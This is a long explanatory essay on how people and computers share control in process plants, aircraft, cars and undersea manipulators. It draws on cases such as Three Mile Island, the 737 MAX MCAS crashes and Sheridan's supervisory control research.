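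Automated plants still depend on people. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to include the operator's role in their analysis, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026). Closing a valve after an alarm can count as one of the plant's layers of protection, while closing the wrong valve can count as the start of an accident.

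Distance and danger give designers another reason to move people away from the process. By 1978, engineers had a strong case for replacing divers with remotely operated machines in undersea work. Divers were reaching the greatest depths they could survive, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Deeper dives also required longer decompression. A crewed submersible could protect people, but its pressure hull and life support made it far more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew. Some video cameras already worked in dimmer light than the human eye can, and sonar could form images in water too cloudy for either.

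These reasons justify a remote machine but not yet a computer, since a person on a ship can work a mechanical arm by hand through a cable. The computer became attractive because the arms were slower and clumsier than human hands, and the operator often had a poor or delayed view. A vehicle without a cable usually has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater. If the vehicle is 3 kilometres away, the operator sees the result of a command at least 4 seconds after sending it. The moving and waiting that Ferrell observed would then make even simple jobs slow, but a computer on the vehicle can correct the arm's movements without waiting for a signal from the ship.

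Some undersea tasks are always the same, and ordinary automation can handle them, but many are different each time. In 1978 no machine could plan such varied work by itself, so engineers proposed adding a modest computer to the vehicle and leaving the planning to a person. The case for leaving planning to a person weakens as machines get better at it, but the case for a computer on the vehicle remains, because signals sent by sound through water are still limited by the speed of sound.

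### Human error

Accident reports often list human error as a cause. People can't make mistakes in a task that a machine does for them, so automation seems likely to reduce accidents. Lackman and Söderlund object to the evidence behind this argument. Investigators write a report when an operator's mistake causes an accident, but usually nobody writes one when an operator notices a problem early and fixes it. Accident reports therefore leave out most of people's successes, and the size of this bias is unknown because those successes usually go unrecorded.

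A more careful version of the argument is that designers should assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared the strengths of people and machines. Engineers still call such a comparison a Fitts list.

| What people did better in 1951 | What machines did better in 1951 |
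|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | Doing routine, repetitive tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
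| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries are out of date. For example, computers now store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember. Bainbridge also cites several writers who had concluded by the early 1980s that the method itself was no longer enough. It treats the tasks as separate and ignores how the person and the computer will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. Lackman and Söderlund add that people's abilities depend on training, experience and surroundings, all of which automation changes. A designer who gives fault-finding to the operator because people are good at it may also take away the daily work that made them good at it.

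Bainbridge also answers designers who see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him. Designers make mistakes too, she argues, and their mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures to prove this. People who had collected the data were reluctant to publish them, because some kinds of error are more likely to be reported than others and experts may disagree about where an error came from.

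Individual cases do support her. In 1989 a prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed on landing. Stein attributes the crash to an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces could not move as fast as the control program required. Engineers redesigned the program, but another crash followed in 1993 for similar reasons, and only the next redesign succeeded. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its designers had included a check to stop the thrust reversers from opening in flight. The wheels slid, so the software did not detect the landing and the pilots could not brake in time.

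A design error can also defeat the usual protection against equipment failure. Stein estimates that even very good electronic equipment fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Engineers therefore install several identical channels and let them vote, so that a system with three channels keeps working after one has failed. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But if all three channels run the same faulty program, they make the same mistake at once, and voting can't detect it. The X-29 therefore had three simpler analogue channels as a backup to its three digital ones. Unlike a tired pilot's mistake, a mistake in the program is present on every flight until someone finds it.

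Bainbridge's other reply is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves behind the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little help in doing them. In many plants, normal running is automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. The operators at Texas City were starting up their tower when it overflowed. Stein traces the start of the Chernobyl accident to a step between two automatic modes. While switching to a different set of power detectors, an operator forgot to engage the mode that held the power steady, and the power collapsed.

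Automation can increase the number of mistakes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an operator does 90 easy tasks, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in each, and 10 hard tasks, with a 1 in 50 chance. On average, the easy tasks produce 0.09 errors and the hard ones 0.20, or 0.29 in all. Automating the easy tasks removes 90% of the tasks but less than a third of the errors. If the operator then gets less practice and knows less about the state of the plant, the chance of an error in each hard task might rise to 1 in 30. The 10 hard tasks would produce 0.33 errors, more than all 100 tasks did before. Whether this happens in a real plant depends on how much the easy tasks contributed to the operator's skill and knowledge, which designers rarely measure.

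Automation can also create new tasks. Leveson gives the example of cockpit automation that requires pilots to type in data while approaching an airport, when they are already busy and should be looking out for other aircraft.

### Why designers keep people

Designers usually keep a person in the loop because they cannot foresee everything. Leveson argues that people stay in control systems because they can depart from the procedure when the designers' assumptions prove wrong. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a surge through its power supply. As Lackman and Söderlund recount, the reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several backup power units, and two of the four emergency diesel generators did not start. The operators also lost some instruments and could not see the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes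 they connected the two generators by hand, recovered the instruments and confirmed that the shutdown was working.

The investigation concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power systems had failed and nobody had acted within eight hours. Two of the four were still working, so the plant was not that close to disaster. Lackman and Söderlund chose Forsmark and Vandellos because operators had helped in both incidents, so the two cases show that people can rescue a plant but not how often they do.

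Bainbridge gives two other reasons for keeping human operators, cost and public acceptance. Automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product justifies, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge. Neither reason depends on whether the person can do the job. An operator kept to reassure the public only has to be present, and one kept because automation was too expensive needs to know a particular set of tasks. An operator who has to deal with the unforeseen needs much more, including an up-to-date understanding of the process, regular practice, and controls that still work when the computer does not. A company that keeps operators because of cost or appearances may provide none of these and still expect them to save the plant in an emergency.

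## Computer-mediated control

In computer-mediated control, software carries the person's commands to the machine and may also filter, limit or add to them. A surgical robot's software can filter out the tremor in a surgeon's hand, an airliner's computers can limit how steeply the pilot banks, and a car's lane-keeping system can add its own push to the steering wheel. The software also determines what the person sees of the process, in what form and with what delay. The process drifts if the person stops commanding it, unlike in supervisory control.

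A pilot in direct control uses cables to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, and can feel the air pushing back on them. *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992) notes that computerised flight controls remove this connection. It cites the researcher Bernotat, who objected that pilots of such aircraft still need to sense directly how the aircraft is performing. Designers can give the stick an artificial feel, but the pilot then feels only what the designers chose to include.

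### From the stick to the control surface

Fly-by-wire replaces the cables between the stick and the control surfaces with computers and electrical signals. When the pilot of an airliner such as the Airbus A320 pulls back on the stick in normal flight, the system works as follows:

1. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the stick.
2. The flight control computers turn that measurement into a demand. A pull backwards demands a certain upward acceleration, and a push sideways demands a certain rate of roll.
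3. Other sensors measure the aircraft's actual motion and airspeed, and the computers compare the motion with the demand.
4. The computers calculate how far each control surface should move to reduce the difference, and keep the result within set limits.
5. Electrical signals go to hydraulic actuators, which move the surfaces.

The computers repeat this cycle many times a second, so the elevators may keep moving while the stick is still.

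The calculation in the fourth step accounts for airspeed. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so 2 degrees of elevator at 300 knots have the same effect as 8 degrees at 150 knots. A pilot using a plain cable system has to learn to make smaller movements at high speed, whereas fly-by-wire gives much the same response to the same pull at either speed.

Computer-mediated control makes an aircraft easier to fly but can hide a fault, just as automatic corrections can hide a drift in a plant. If damage makes the elevators less effective, the pilot may not notice until the elevators reach the end of their travel.

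When an A320 pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft roughly holds its course through gusts because computers correct its acceleration and roll. They do not correct its position, so if a crosswind carries the aircraft to the left of the runway, it stays to the left until the pilot steers it back. The pilot is therefore still controlling the flight path, rather than supervising computers that control it.

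### Limits that yield and limits that do not

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Envelope protection is software that helps keep the aircraft within that range. On an A320 in normal operation, the computers limit the load to 2.5 g (two and a half times the aircraft's weight) and the bank to 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome this force and bank further.

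Each design has a case, and a made-up emergency shows both. Suppose an airliner is diving at 20 degrees towards the ground at 160 metres a second, about 310 knots. When the pilot pulls up with a load of *n* g, the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of roughly

*r* = *v*² / ((*n* − 1) × *g*)

and loses a height of *r* × (1 − cos 20°) before it levels out.

| Load in the pull-up | Radius of the curve | Height lost |
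|---|---|---|
| 1.8 g | 3,260 m | 197 m |
| 2.5 g | 1,740 m | 105 m |
| 3.5 g | 1,040 m | 63 m |

With a limit the pilot cannot override, the pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get 2.5 g without judging how much the wings will bear. A frightened pilot without that protection might pull only 1.8 g and lose another 92 metres. If the limit resists the pull but can be overridden, the pilot can choose to exceed it. Airliners must withstand one and a half times their limit load, here 3.75 g, without breaking up, so pulling 3.5 g might bend the aircraft permanently but would save a further 42 metres. The resistance would also help a cautious pilot, who could pull until it began.

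In this example, the fixed limit helps a timid pilot more than it hinders a bold one. Whether it saves more lives depends on how often pilots pull too gently and how often they need more than the limit allows, and neither frequency can be worked out from the arithmetic.

A stronger reason for letting the pilot override the software is that the software may be wrong about the situation. At Warsaw, a check intended to prevent an accident in flight kept the pilots from braking on the ground. Leveson warns that designs meant to prevent mistakes must not also prevent people from intervening when the designers' assumptions are wrong. She says designers must decide whether the person or the computer has final authority when the two conflict.

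Pilots who rely on a protection also have to know when it is missing. Leveson mentions an A320 accident in which a protection worked in every configuration of the automation except the one the autopilot was using. On Air France 447, ice in the airspeed sensors caused the computers to withdraw the protection against stalling.

### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a computer can also work on the same task. In 1978, Sheridan and another engineer, William Verplank, distinguished shared control, in which both work on the task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink staged a debate on the two for their students over ten years and set it out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). Abbink argues for sharing control in cars, de Winter argues for trading it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

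Abbink favours haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the computer's forces through the steering wheel or pedals. A motor and the driver both apply turning forces to the steering wheel, and the car responds to the sum. If the motor pushes left and the driver wants to go straight, the driver has to push right just as hard. The driver can overpower the motor without switching it off. In traded control, the computer steers alone until the driver takes over, and even a small movement of the wheel may switch the automation off. One car can use both arrangements, with shared steering and cruise control that controls the speed alone.

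Abbink limits the term "shared control" to tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone in the right conditions. The computers of an unstable aircraft such as the X-29 do not share control with the pilot, because the pilot could not do the computers' part. A warning buzzer does not count either, because the driver still has to take all the action.

Haptic steering falls between computer-mediated and supervisory control. In a simulator study that Abbink cites, cars stayed on the road when drivers let go of the wheel but kept to the lane less well. The driver and the steering motor together did better than either alone.

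Abbink argues that as long as drivers have to step in when the automation fails, they should never stop steering. A driver who feels what the automation is doing can notice when it goes wrong. In another simulator study, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off the road. Abbink accepts that traded control works in airliners, but points out that pilots have long training, strict procedures and usually more time to react.

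De Winter replies that sharing control brings small benefits and new problems. On a narrow road in a simulator, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres when sharing control. They also used the help to drive faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. If the driver tries to overtake while the computer steers to stay in the lane, they push against each other. When both steer the same way, the forces may be too weak to feel, and the driver may not be able to tell whether the system is on.

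De Winter also thinks that a total failure just before a bend is too rare to decide the matter. He prefers to count all the crashes, and uses a simulator study of emergency steering to do so. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He calculates the following collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions |
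|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

According to de Winter, automation alone would do better even if it steered into a crash in a quarter of emergencies. Strong guidance prevented many of the drivers' mistakes, but it could also be too strong to overpower when the automation was wrong.

Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison. Automatic braking, for example, may act only when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and drivers do not rely on it in ordinary driving. De Winter accuses Abbink of choosing a definition that excludes the evidence against his position. De Winter's numbers are a good reason to let a computer act alone when a person has no time to act well. But they come from emergencies, so they do not show who should steer during ordinary driving, when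 drivers' attention may wander.

Petermeijer suggests choosing between trading and sharing control according to how much warning the car can give. On a motorway, a car may be able to detect the limits of its abilities early enough to hand control to the driver safely, which favours trading. On a city street it often cannot, so the driver should share control or at least keep both hands near the wheel. He cites a Mercedes-Benz system that drove by itself on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h and gave ten seconds' warning. In ten seconds a car covers 167 metres at that speed and 333 metres at 120 km/h, so at the higher speed the sensors would have to detect trouble twice as far ahead.

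This rule seems sensible, but in 2022 it was still a hypothesis. Few experiments had directly compared sharing and trading control. In one test-track experiment that did, the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers preferred shared control, which let them correct the path without switching the automation off, even though they felt the wheel push back.

### A predictor for a delayed vehicle

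Operators of a distant vehicle have to move it and then wait to see the result, because the picture on their screen is delayed. In 1978, Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed drawing a symbol on that picture to show where the vehicle would be after carrying out the operator's latest commands.

His example was a vehicle about 5,000 feet away that communicated by sound, so a signal took one second each way. A coarse television picture contained 80,000 bits, and the link carried 10,000 bits a second, so each picture took eight seconds to send. The operator received each picture nine seconds after the camera took it, and any response took another second to reach the vehicle.

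The predictor uses a simple model of how the vehicle moves, stored on a computer beside the operator. When the operator pushes the joystick, the command goes to both the vehicle and the model, and the symbol moves at once. The operator can therefore steer the symbol continuously, and the real vehicle follows the same path a little later. Each new picture shows the surroundings from a more recent position.

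Verplank tested the idea in a simulation where operators followed two straight ridges across rough ground. Without the predictor, they could keep track of a ridge only by moving extremely slowly, and covering one took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the predictor, they moved almost continuously and covered both ridges in three minutes, using 23 pictures.

He also found that sending a picture only when the operator asked for one worked better than sending one every eight seconds. It took about as long overall but needed only a third to a half as many pictures. Suppose the operator makes a short move immediately after receiving a picture. The camera took the next scheduled picture a second before the operator sent the command, so that picture cannot show the move, and the operator has to wait 16 seconds for the one after it. A picture requested at the end of the move arrives in 10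 seconds and shows the result.

Verplank called these results preliminary. The simulated vehicle moved very simply and without a current, so the predictions could hardly be wrong. In the sea, an unnoticed current of 0.2 metres a second would carry the vehicle 2 to 3.6 metres from its predicted position during the 10 to 18 seconds the prediction has to cover. Verplank suggested using locator beacons, which could cut that time to as little as 2 seconds and the error to 0.4 metres. The computer could also estimate the current by comparing the predicted and measured positions.

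### When the display hides the process

The operator knew that Verplank's symbol was a prediction. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, however, an indicator light led operators to mistake a command for its result. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the control-room light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve.

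The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. But like the lights in the Air Force explosion, it could not show when a valve had failed to respond to a command.

The leak went on for about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed another valve in the same line, according to the news site BTW Media. They had other clues in the meantime, including unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument combined these to show directly that the valve was open, so the operators had to work it out despite a light that suggested it was closed.

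Even correct data can be hard to use. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the screen that a mission controller was watching when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13. The tank's pressure rose to 1,008 pounds per square inch and three seconds later had fallen to 19. The screen showed these values only as changing digits among dozens of others, and it did not keep earlier values. The controllers took 54 minutes to realise what had happened. A graph of pressure over time would have kept the spike and the collapse visible to anyone who looked a minute later.

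Woods and colleagues recommend that displays show related values together, highlight changes and mark departures from what the operator should expect. They also describe a "keyhole effect", in which a computer may hold hundreds of displays but the operator sees only the few on the screen. To find a problem, the operator has to guess which display to open next, often at the busiest moment.

The way people enter commands also matters. Ballas and colleagues tested the effects of displays and controls separately in an experiment where subjects tracked a target with a joystick while classifying aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. When the tracking became hard, a computer took over the classifying and later gave it back. Some subjects saw a moving map and others a table, and some used a touchscreen and others a keypad. The results supported the prediction that a map and touchscreen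 would help people resume classifying quickly, but selecting items directly on the screen could also interfere with the tracking. Only two of the 20 subjects were pilots, so the experiment is a poor guide to cockpits in general.

### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves or what its controls mean. A mode error happens when a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

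In 1992, an A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, and a mode error may have been one of the causes. The pilots appear to have entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot would have read the entry that way in another mode, but in the active mode it read it as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the pilots intended.

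Leveson describes how the pilots may have put the autopilot in the wrong mode. To follow a heading from air traffic control, they may have pressed a button that changed how the autopilot steered left and right. The button also changed how the autopilot interpreted the descent setting, so the pilots could have changed the steering correctly without noticing the effect on the descent.

In this case, the autopilot was flying and the pilots were giving it targets, so their role was supervisory. But the same kind of error can occur whenever software interprets a person's input, as when someone types in a word processor without noticing that each letter replaces an old one. Leveson suggests separating the two autopilot functions or requiring a different entry for each, such as "3.3" and "3,300". A clearer mode label would also help, but a busy pilot can miss it. Different entries would make the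 mistake harder to commit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a hard case because its pilots were flying by hand when software moved part of the tail. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked.

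MCAS acted only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. It used the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

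The stabiliser could therefore end up further out of place after each correction by the pilot. Suppose MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, its maximum at low speed, and the pilot moved it back by 2 degrees. After five such rounds, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place, and the pilot would have to pull hard on the control column to keep the nose up.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered the movement, and MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing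 all 189 people on board.

The cockpit warnings and displays made the problem harder to identify. The same faulty reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. No display showed that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, and neither the pilots' manual nor their training had mentioned the system. They had to infer what was happening from the turning trim wheel, the pull on the column and the movement of the nose.

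A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When they switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so they switched it off again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The pilots could therefore override MCAS, but only if they recognised that the stabiliser was moving without their input.

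The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019 showed that recognising the problem might not be enough. After MCAS had acted twice, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric control of it. The flight data suggest that the stabiliser motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. The pilots made two brief corrections, MCAS acted five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

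Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the stick shaker or the other alerts. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it at once, and classed the hazard as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

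The successful flight is evidence that a crew could save the aircraft, but it is weak support for a design that depended on every crew doing so. According to the NTSB, the assumptions used to approve the aircraft did not match what pilots experienced when several alarms sounded together. The NTSB recommended that US regulators require Boeing to consider the combined effect of cockpit alerts on pilots' responses, and called for systems that show pilots more clearly what to do first.

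## Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person gives a computer a goal, and the computer makes the corrections needed to reach it. Sheridan, Verplank and a graduate student, Thurston Brooks, defined the term in 1978 while designing controls for undersea vehicles. They had in mind a device with sensors, actuators and a computer that can decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors the device from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

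The definition requires a device that can close a control loop without the person, which excludes a mechanical arm that only copies its operator's movements. The device can do this only for short periods and under restricted conditions, so the definition also excludes a machine that needs nobody. Sooner or later the device finishes its instructions or encounters a situation they don't cover, and a person has to act. The person acts only from time to time, which excludes a pilot with a sidestick, who has to keep commanding the aircraft.

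Some engineers use "supervisory control" more loosely. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report, also counts arrangements in which a computer processes the data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed control actions. By that definition, an A320 pilot would be supervising the aircraft even while steering it by hand. The stricter definition is more useful because it keeps computer-mediated control separate.

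### Keeping the delay out of the fast loop

The idea of supervisory control came from work in the 1960s on manipulators with a signal delay. Ferrell's operators coped by moving and then waiting, which was accurate but slow. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the problem then arose on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that a person could direct a machine in deep space as a supervisor directs a subordinate, by sending it goals and leaving the details to a computer on the machine.

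*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes an arrangement with two computers. One sits beside the supervisor and turns button presses or movements into compact instructions. The other is on the distant device, where it interprets the instructions, reads the sensors, drives the motors and reports back only what the supervisor needs. When the device's hand touches an object, the signal travels only a few metres to the second computer and back to the motors, so the loop that controls the grip is fast however far away the supervisor is. The long delay between supervisor and device affects only the goals going out and the reports coming back.

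Suppose a job takes 30 seconds by hand with no delay and needs 12 pauses for feedback. With a 5-second delay, each pause lasts 5.2 seconds, including the operator's reaction time, and the job takes about 92 seconds. If a supervisor instead takes 20 seconds to choose and send an instruction, and the computer, slower than a person, takes 40 seconds to carry it out, the job takes 65 seconds because the supervisor waits for only one delay. With a 1-second delay, the job takes 44 seconds by hand and 61 seconds with supervision. In this example, supervision is faster once the delay exceeds about 2.5 seconds.

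Supervision also reduces the amount of data that must pass between person and machine. This matters under water, where sound carries far less data than a cable. *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research* (Doelling, 1981) gives the rate for ordinary television as 47 million bits a second. In trials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people removed nuts and put pegs in holes while watching pictures sent at no more than 20,000 bits a second. They worked the arm by hand and still needed a picture to guide every movement, whereas a supervisor may need one only before and after the job.

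The delay still matters when something goes wrong. If an arm moves at 10 centimetres a second and signals take 5 seconds to go out and back, the arm travels half a metre between the first sign of trouble and when the supervisor's stop command takes effect. The computer on the device therefore needs its own rules for stopping. Sheridan adds that this computer is useful even without a signal delay, because a slipping object may need a faster response than a person can give.

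An early test, McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), gave mixed results. Two operators had to use a pair of simulated jaws on a screen to pick up a block and lower it into a narrow hole. They could do everything by hand or use three automatic routines, one to grip and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. The operators still had to bring the jaws close enough for each routine to work.

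| Signal delay | Operator | Average commands by hand | Average commands with routines | Average time by hand | Average time with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D.B. | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 s | 140 s |
| None | K.C. | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 s | 129 s |
| 12.8 s | D.B. | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 s | 207 s |
| 12.8 s | K.C. | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 s | 286 s |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third but did not clearly save time. The operators still had to give 16 to 20 commands and wait to see what had happened. Sending goals removes the waiting only if each goal covers enough of the job. Both men nevertheless found the task much easier with the routines, and D.B. objected when he had to do it by hand again. Without a delay, the routines slowed the work, which irritated both men.

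### Teaching an arm to remove a nut

In a 1979 report, Brooks and Sheridan wrote that a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and trusts. Sheridan's later and better-known list is plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. SUPERMAN, the system Brooks built at MIT, shows what each function involves. It had a mechanical arm with six joints, a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, and a box of buttons for giving instructions. One of its jobs was to take a nut off a bolt.

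To plan the job, the supervisor had to decide how the computer would detect that the nut was off. The computer could not see the nut, but it could measure the positions of the arm's joints and the turning forces on them, and estimate from these how hard the hand was pulling. The plan was therefore to give the nut half a turn, pull on it, and check whether it resisted.

The supervisor taught the arm partly by demonstration. To record a position, he moved the arm there by hand control and pressed a button. He set forces and distances with a dial. The 1978 version of the program had 14 lines. In it, Y is the direction along the bolt, and the numbers are on the machine's own scales.

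| Line | Command | Effect when the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | The computer measures the recorded positions from wherever the hand is at the start |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of each half-turn |
| 3 | DPATH | The hand goes to the recorded position on the nut and stops |
| 4 | GRASP, 200 | The jaws close with a force of 200 |
| 5 | DPATH | The hand turns 180 degrees to a second recorded position |
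| 6 | INCREMENT Y, 300 | The hand moves 300 steps in the direction that would pull the nut off |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | If the nut resists with a force above 100, the computer goes to line 8; if not, it skips to line 9 |
| 8 | GO TO 2 | The nut is still on, so the computer jumps to line 10 |
| 9 | GO TO 3 | The nut is free, so the computer jumps to line 14 |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the steps for a nut that is still on |
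| 11 | INCREMENT Y, −300 | The hand moves back to where it was before the pull |
| 12 | OPEN | The jaws let go of the nut |
| 13 | GO TO 1 | The computer returns to line 2 for another half-turn |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | The job ends with the nut in the jaws |

If the nut needed five full turns, the computer went through the loop ten times. On the first nine pulls the nut resisted, so the hand let go, turned back and gripped again. On the tenth, the force stayed below 100 and the program ended. A second, shorter program put the nut in a box. Its first command was ABSOLUTE instead of RELATIVE because the box was always in the same place. The supervisor could join the two programs and save them under one button. For the next nut, he only had to place the hand and press the button.

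The person chose the nut, the starting position, the strength of the grip and the force that counted as resistance. The computer determined when to stop turning by applying the person's rule to its own measurements. It also calculated how to move the six joints so that they all arrived together.

The rule can fail in ways that the computer would not detect. If the jaws slip off the nut during the pull, the force stays low and the program ends as though the nut were free. If they slip around the nut without turning it, the nut resists every pull, and none of the program's 14 lines limits the number of attempts. Brooks's program for fastening a bolt had more checks. It measured the turning force during the first full turn to detect crossed threads, then pulled back to test whether the threads had caught.

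Failures like these are the reason for monitoring. While SUPERMAN ran, a pointer on the screen showed the current line of the program, and two television screens showed the arm. The supervisor could also test a new program by running it one line at a time. The computer checked the force on every joint. If the arm hit something, it backed away, beeped and stopped until the supervisor decided what to do.

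The supervisor could intervene without ending the job. He could press the stop button to freeze the arm, then continue, jump to another part of the program or return to hand control. He could also take over at once by pulling on the control handle. An emergency button cut the power.

Taking over from the program by hand caused a problem when the control handle was a copy of the arm and the arm was designed to follow the handle's position. The handle stayed still while the program moved the arm, so reconnecting them directly would have made the arm jump to match the handle. Moving the handle along with the arm was impractical because some of the arm's movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow. Brooks and Sheridan therefore kept the difference in position at the moment of takeover and removed it gradually. A small difference was usually gone before the operator noticed.

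In a test, two operators watched the arm draw a path and took control when it entered a marked circle. Each then had to steer quickly and accurately around an imaginary wall. Both were about two seconds faster on average with the gradually corrected handle than with a joystick that set the arm's speed. They still wanted both controls, because a large mismatch could make the arm move in an unexpected direction.

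The last function, learning, takes place between jobs. A supervisor who sees the nut fall can set a stronger grip, and one who sees the jaws slip can add another check. SUPERMAN could also store some changes itself. When a tool rack had shifted slightly, a command called ADAPT recorded the rack's new position for the next run. The change was permanent, and a position recorded by mistake would spoil every later run, so Brooks and Sheridan advised using the command with discretion.

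### Comparing supervision with manual control

Brooks and Sheridan compared SUPERMAN's automatic programs with four kinds of manual control. Two set the arm's speed, using either a switch for each joint or a joystick. The other two used a handle whose movements the arm copied, with or without force feedback. The operators worked from one or two television pictures, with no signal delay.

The six tasks were fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. Of the seven participants, four had practised for an average of 20 hours, two had practised for only three, and the seventh, Brooks, had more than 200 hours of experience. The full design needed 1,120 runs, which the experimenters cut to 680 by calculating some of the supervised times. For the nut and valve tasks, they summed the time a person took to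 bring the hand to the task and the fixed time the computer took to finish it.

Brooks and Sheridan reported in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that supervision was faster overall than every kind of manual control except the handle with force feedback. The advantage was greatest for fetching and returning a tool, where the supervisor only pressed a button. For sorting blocks and digging, people using either kind of handle were faster than the computer. For the valve task, supervision was faster than every kind of manual control when the operator had one picture, but faster than only the slower kinds when the operator had two.

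The computer performed worse than the best manual control partly because it needed time to calculate its movements. People also adapted and combined their movements as they went, while the computer followed more rigid paths. The two beginners gained more from supervision than the trained operators did, which would make sense if the programs supplied skill that the beginners lacked.

Supervision generally reduced errors, such as collisions and dropped nuts, but it also introduced a new one. When sorting blocks, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket. A person moving the block by hand could have changed direction on the way. In supervisory control, a single wrong instruction can produce a whole sequence of wrong movements, all executed as instructed.

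The experiments understated the advantage of supervisory control by leaving out signal delay, which would have slowed manual control much more. However, the measured times also excluded writing the programs, which favored supervisory control. A program that takes ten minutes to write and test and saves 30 seconds per use saves time overall only after 20 uses. Many undersea jobs are different every time, so some programs might never reach that point.

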